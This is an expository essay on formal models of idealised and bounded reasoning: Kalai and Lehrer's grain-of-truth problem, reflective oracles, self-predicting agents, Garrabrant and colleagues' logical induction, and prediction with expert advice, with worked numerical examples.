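This is an example of the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. This weight is the grain of truth. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is unsure which of them the others are using. The computable strategies don't qualify, because a player who can learn to predict all of them is not computable.

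Small sets of strategies can work, as in one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor describe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or forever, but defects permanently once anyone defects. A player who is unsure when the other will defect does best to defect just before the round that worries them most, which is also a strategy in the set. But the players know the game in advance and consider very few of the possible strategies.

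Giving the players copies of each other's programs doesn't help. If Alice finds Bob's choice by running his program, and his program finds her choice by running hers, neither program ever finishes.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the oracle themselves. Each question asks whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability above a given fraction p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random, with any odds.

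An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about programs that use it, because a program could ask about itself and do the opposite. Suppose program D asks the reflective oracle whether D outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. D then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that D outputs 1 | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
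| 1 | 0 | Always no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any odds |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always yes |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so a reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin flip. D can't contradict the oracle, because the probability is exactly at the threshold, where the rule allows either answer. This also means that nobody can use the oracle to establish that a probability is exactly 1/2.

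Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns 1 a fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and assigns 0 the remainder. It does the same for any other program that might not halt, so every program defines a probability measure. This removes the obstacle that arose for the computable measures, where no program could list exactly the right ones, because the list can now include every program. Wyeth and colleagues show that the resulting class contains a measure that dominates all the others.

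Putnam's construction doesn't defeat this measure. A program could use the oracle to estimate the measure's forecast at each step and output the bit it forecasts as less likely. If these bits were not random, the measure would come to predict them, because it dominates the program that produces them. The oracle must therefore keep giving random answers, so the bits are partly random and the measure can predict only their probabilities.

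The best strategies also belong to the class. Suppose a player has two actions, whose values v and w lie between 0 and 1. The player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (v − w + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal. This avoids the problem of ties, which is one reason that AIXI's choices are hard to compute.

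Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to address the grain-of-truth problem. Their players need not know the game or even that they have opponents. They use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acting as if it were true for a while, and then drawing another. Players who instead maximised expected reward might decide that experimenting was too dangerous and never find out whether other actions were better. According to Leike's summary of the result in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the players converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game.

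At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, although the first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. No reflective oracle is computable, because a computable one would yield a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, and no such predictor can exist. Agents that use a limit-computable reflective oracle are therefore on the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy as M's forecasts. They can learn to predict one another, but no ordinary computer can run one exactly.

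According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, that paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They now give one for known, repeated games whose players simply maximise expected reward. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each bit about half the time. This happens without either player trying to be unpredictable, because their two options become equally valuable and the oracle's random answers decide between them.

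Dean Foster and Peyton Young had found a reason to think this impossible. They showed that adding a small random amount to each payoff means the players almost never face an exact tie, so they don't randomise. The players then can't both choose rationally and learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that within the class the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. The reply is correct, but the theorem depends heavily on exact ties, which a program estimating the two values could never confirm.

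The players must also share the same reflective oracle. Different oracles can break ties differently and assign different probabilities to programs that might run forever. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for people, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that is only trying to predict itself.

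### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023, researchers proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behavior as well as its environment. It replaces planning ahead with estimating how much reward each action would bring if it then behaved as it predicts it will. Its designers assumed that the class of strategies it considers includes its own, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles.

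*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent considering that hypothesis. The agent predicts its observations and actions together, so its actions can be evidence about what other agents will do.

Suppose such an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a near copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent thinks that, whichever action it takes, the copy will do the same with probability 0.9.

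- If it cooperates, it expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points.
- If it defects, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points.

It therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs it would cooperate whenever the probability of a match was above 5/7. A player who treats the copy's choice as independent of their own would defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the universal prior itself favors worlds with similar agents. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. The description of a universe with two copies of the agent needs to include that program only once, plus a short instruction to reuse it. If the second agent is instead unrelated and has a program of the same length, the description needs about 1,000 more bits. The prior therefore gives a copy vastly more weight than any particular unrelated partner. But there are about 2^1,000 possible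 partners of that length, and together they could outweigh the copy. The prior makes similarity a serious possibility from the start, but the agent needs evidence to become confident of it.

Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles so that the agent's hypotheses include universes containing agents like itself. They prove that if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, their play converges to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is approximately the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if an agent did something it never does.

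The step from prediction to cooperation also depends on evidential decision theory, which is disputed. This theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. A causal decision theorist could accept all of the agent's forecasts, including the 0.9, and still defect, because neither choice would affect what the copy does.

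## Standards that a computable reasoner can meet

An ordinary computer can't run a reflective oracle exactly, learn every computable sequence or work out every consequence of its data. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore looked for standards of good reasoning that a program could meet. The earliest proposals dropped the requirement of logical omniscience and kept as much of probability theory as possible.

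### Probabilities that thinking can change

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking, without any new observation. In chess, for example, both players see the whole board and the rules determine whether White can force a win, so an ideal Bayesian agent would give a forced win a probability of 0 or 1 from the start. A program that looks three moves ahead might give it a probability of 0.6, then raise it to 0.9 after looking ten moves ahead.

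"Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), by the philosopher Ian Hacking, makes a related proposal. The axioms of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself. Hacking applied this requirement only once someone has proved the implication. Under his rule, a person who has not yet done the calculation can assign a probability of 1/10 to the 87,653rd digit of π being a 7, an example used in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016).

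Hacking also had to weaken the usual argument for coherence, that an incoherent person will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker who knows one more logical fact than the customer can guarantee a profit. For example, a bookmaker who has calculated that the digit isn't a 7 can charge the customer 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is.

This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives. A person could be almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is 9, and would break no rule until someone calculated the digit.

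Lopez-Wild keeps the ordinary axioms and instead requires that a program be able to compute the agent's probabilities, with no limit on time or memory. The argument is that "ought" implies "can", so a norm that no computable agent can satisfy isn't a norm for real agents. Lopez-Wild proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no computable probability measure can behave like a lottery that some philosophers allow, in which every whole number has probability zero but one is certain to win. From this, Lopez-Wild concludes that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes must add up to the probability that one of them occurs.

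A computable reasoner can be coherent about streams of bits, but not about arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic. We could then go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, choosing one whose probability, given everything accepted so far, was above 1/3. This would produce a consistent theory that decided every sentence, and a program could list it. J. Barkley Rosser's strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out, so a computable reasoner can at best approach coherence about arithmetic.

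### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a way to judge such a reasoner before its beliefs become coherent. They treat its probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 0.6 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 60 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices every day.

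A slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, makes all the listed theorems true, and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It may still contain other contradictions that deduction has not yet exposed.

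A trader is a program that issues an order each day, specifying how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell given the prices up to that day. It must produce its order for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

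A trader can profit without waiting for its shares to pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list of proved sentences, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### A trader that exploits a neglected pattern

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this general claim. For each input n, let φ(n) be the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on n. Each φ(n) is easy to write down, and running the program on n eventually proves it, but the run is slow. Suppose the proof of φ(n) arrives on day 10n.

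A market whose prices don't reflect the pattern sells a share of φ(n) for 60 cents on day n. The trader buys one share, waits for φ(n) to be proved, and then buys a share of the current day's sentence.

| Day | What happens | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys φ(1) | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 10 | Proof of φ(1); buys φ(10) | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| 100 | Proof of φ(10); buys φ(100) | $0.20 | $1.20 |
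| 1,000 | Proof of φ(100); buys φ(1,000) | $0.60 | $1.60 |

The trader never risks more than 60 cents and gains another 40 cents with each proof, so it exploits the market. For the market to avoid this, the price of φ(n) on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof is still 9n days away. The same argument works if the proofs take vastly longer.

An order must vary continuously with the prices. This trader could buy a full share at 60 cents or less, half a share at 70 cents and none at 80. Without this rule, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The trader would buy it below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, making a profit at any price. If orders must change gradually, the trader neither buys nor sells at some price in between. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random when a probability is exactly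 at the threshold.

### An algorithm that no efficient trader can exploit

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues satisfies the criterion for any computable deductive process. It has four parts.

1. List the traders. No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time. The algorithm instead pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it exceeds that time limit. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it makes no trade that day. Every pair is now an efficient trader, and every efficient trader is somewhere on the list.
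2. Limit their losses. For each trader and each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. Combine them. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that.
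4. Set the prices. The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. An adjustment rule adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, the theorem guarantees prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit from either trade. For example, a trader that orders 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling, makes no trade at 80 cents. The fixed-point prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough.

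The combined trader's daily gains of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1. If one copy of a trader gained G dollars, the combined trader would gain at least 2^(−k−b) · G − 2. If G could grow without limit, the combined trader's gain would eventually exceed $1, which is impossible. So no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

### What every logical inductor learns

The theorems about logical inductors mostly have the same form of proof: if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit them.

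The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents from every swing by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the limiting prices are 50 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 70 cents for "A or B". A trader can sell one share each of A and B for a total of 80 cents and buy a share of "A or B" for 70. The payouts cancel out in every consistent world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

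Limiting coherence alone is easy. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof, and would end up with the right probabilities for all the theorems. Logical inductors also have to recognise patterns early. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs take. Prices also come to respect logical relations before anyone knows which sentences are true. For example, if a program is known to output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, the prices of the three possible outputs for input n will add up to nearly $1 by day n.

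When no efficient method can predict the answers, the prices converge to the right frequency. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the probability that such a digit is a 7 tends to 1/10. This gives a reason to reject unfounded certainty about the 10^100th digit, which Hacking's proposal did not, although it applies only to a whole sequence of such claims.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Oakes's theorem ruled out calibration on every sequence, but logical inductors have a qualified guarantee. Among sentences to which a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true converges to about 80% if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case in which it doesn't converge. Sentences are arranged in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on the parity of one distant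 digit of π. A good reasoner should assign each sentence a probability of about 50%, but each new cluster is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the proportion of true sentences keeps fluctuating.

If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. A logical inductor may become unjustifiably certain on some days, but it always corrects the error eventually. The price can't converge to zero because a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to zero, the trader would acquire an unlimited number of shares without spending more than its dollar, and each share would be worth $1 in some plausible world.

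### Dominating M without contradicting Putnam

Undecided sentences also let a logical inductor predict ordinary data. We add symbols b1, b2, b3, ... that do not appear in the axioms, and let each one stand for the claim that the corresponding bit of a stream is 1. Each string of bits then corresponds to a combination of these claims, and the limiting price of that combination is the string's probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this probability is at least a fixed positive fraction of the one M assigns. In the limit, the inductor's total surprisal therefore exceeds M's by at most a constant. The limiting prices also form a probability measure, with no probability missing.

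M does not in turn dominate the limiting prices. A stream of bits can label every sentence of arithmetic true or false, and the limiting prices give a positive probability to the set of streams whose labels are consistent with the axioms. M gives this set a probability of zero. Otherwise, because a program can approximate M from below, a program that flipped coins would have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible.

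This does not contradict Putnam. The algorithm is computable, but it computes only each day's prices. The theorem concerns the limit of those prices, which dominates M and therefore learns every computable sequence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) includes this qualification when it describes logical inductors as performing universal induction "given enough time to think".

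No program can calculate how much time is enough. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then determine whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof, and the other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one calculated for that margin, when the price is at least that far below $1. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds because the limiting price is below $1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so the prices have no computable rate of convergence.

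A forecaster who uses the market has to choose a day on which to read each price. Suppose they forecast bit t, given the earlier bits, from the prices on day 10^t. These forecasts are computable, so their diagonal sequence is also computable, and the forecaster never learns to predict it. The limiting prices, like M's forecasts, are limit-computable, and a reasoner who acts on the prices at any finite stage has to accept an error of unknown size.

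### What logical induction leaves out

The theorems do not constrain a logical inductor's prices on any particular day. If someone replaced its prices with zeros on day 23, or on each of the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor, because those days can give a trader only a limited gain. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

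Their proof does limit each trader's gains, but the limit is so large that the guarantee is weak. The combined trader gains less than $1, so the copy of trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. If the trader in the earlier example is number 20 on the list, a budget of $1 is enough, and its limit is about $6.3 million. Gaining 40 cents a proof, it could make more than 15 million successful bets against a market that has not learned the pattern. Each proof takes ten times as long to arrive as the one before, so the last of these bets would fall on a day whose number has millions of digits. Other traders might correct the prices much sooner, but the proof doesn't show when.

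The limit also depends on the order of the list. Moving a trader from place 20 to place 1,000 multiplies it by 2^980. As in the old problem of choosing a universal machine, the choice doesn't affect the asymptotic theorems but greatly affects any finite stretch of reasoning.

The algorithm's running time depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it tries lists of prices. To check one list, it may have to consider every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders, or about 10^30 combinations for 100 sentences. A better design could reduce this work, but no logical inductor for arithmetic can calculate its prices in polynomial time. If one could, an efficient trader could calculate them too. The trader could then use a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. It would buy the sentence if the price is below 50 cents and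 sell it otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents each time. This trade uses the same reasoning as Putnam's argument. The criterion can set a stricter time limit for traders, which permits faster markets that learn fewer patterns.

Computability also rules out some attractive standards for reasoning about mathematics. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true universal claim should approach certainty that it holds for every number. In 2013 Hutter and others defined probabilities that satisfy this condition. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program can approximate any such probabilities, even in the limit, if they are also roughly coherent and never rule out an undecided sentence. Logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. If a universal claim is true but unprovable, the probability they assign to it converges to a value below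 1, although the probability of each instance tends to 1.

### Prediction with expert advice

A reasoner who wants a guarantee that applies now can compare itself with a fixed pool of predictors. Computer scientists call this prediction with expert advice, where an expert is any rule that produces a forecast. The theory does not assume that any expert is right or that the data come from a computable source.

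The reasoner gives each expert i a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to 1, and forecasts the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. It updates them by Bayes' rule, although the weights don't have to represent beliefs about which expert is right.

The reasoner's regret relative to expert i is at most −log₂ w(i), on every sequence and at every step. Sterkenburg's proof is the same as the one for M's dominance. The reasoner's probability for the data is the weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, so it is at least w(i) times expert i's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound. Unlike M's mixture, the pool contains only predictors that the reasoner can run.

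Suppose one weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day, a second gives 50% and a third gives 20%, and all three start with equal weights. It rains on three of the first four days.

| Day | Weights of the three forecasters | Pooled chance of rain | Weather | Surprisal of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | Rain | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.62 | Rain | 0.69 |
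| 3 | 0.69, 0.27, 0.04 | 0.69 | Dry | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.60 | Rain | 0.73 |

The pool's total surprisal is 4.13 bits, and the best forecaster's is 3.29. The difference, 0.84 bits, is the regret, and it is below the limit of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The limit stays the same however many days are forecast. With a million equally weighted forecasters, it would be about 20 bits, or 0.002 bits a day over 10,000 days.

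A pool works like a market. Suppose each forecaster starts with money in proportion to its weight. Every day it bets all its money, split among the possible outcomes according to its own forecast, at prices equal to the pooled forecast. Its share of the total money will then always equal its weight. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their method, logical induction, closely resembles earlier work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a betting market to learn to forecast events. Logical induction extends the market to every sentence of a formal language.

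The pool has a diagonal sequence, on which the reasoner's surprisal is at least one bit per step. But the regret bound implies that no expert in the pool does much better on that sequence. With 1,024 equally weighted experts, the regret is at most ten bits, so after 10,000 steps every expert has a total surprisal of at least 9,990 bits.

Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, and tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. For a computable pool, the corresponding claim is that the reasoner does well whenever any of its experts does well. This holds for total surprisal, but not for the stronger requirement that the reasoner's forecasts approach certainty whenever an expert's do. An expert's forecasts might approach certainty so slowly that its total surprisal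 still grows without limit, and the regret bound then doesn't guarantee that the reasoner's forecasts approach certainty too.

To let new experts join later, the reasoner sets aside a weight for each future place in the pool. It treats an empty place as if it repeated the pooled forecast, which leaves the place's weight unchanged. From the day an expert joins, the reasoner's regret relative to it is at most −log₂ of the weight set aside. If place k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights add up to 1, and the regret relative to the thousandth expert is at most about 20 bits. An expert that is better than the pool by a tenth of a bit per day makes up those 20 bits in 200 days, which addresses Earman's worry that theories proposed late would start with too little probability to succeed.

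### What each standard gives up

| Standard | What a reasoner can achieve | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Good's and Hacking's weaker coherence | Probabilities that respect the logical relations found so far | Any rule for relations that nobody has found yet |
| Lopez-Wild's computable norms | Exact coherence about matters such as streams of bits | Coherence about all of arithmetic, and any limit on time or memory |
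| Logical induction | Prices that no efficient trader can exploit | Any useful guarantee for a particular day |
| Expert advice | Surprisal within −log₂ w(i) bits of expert i's at every step | Any guarantee relative to predictors outside the pool |

For forecasting data, expert advice seems the most useful of these standards, because its bound holds from the first step and anyone can calculate it. But every expert must deliver its forecasts on time and do its own mathematics, so the method can't help a reasoner decide how much to trust a conjecture unless some expert has a good way of judging conjectures. Logical induction applies to any question that can be written in the formal language, including questions about its own future prices, but there may be no way to calculate how long it will take to answer them well.

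Neither logical induction nor a pool of experts includes a way to choose which computations are worth doing. A logical inductor works through its list of traders whether or not anyone needs the answers, and a pool runs all its experts at every step. A reasoner with a spare hour might use it to check a proof, run another expert or collect more data. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that took into account the time and effort of thinking.
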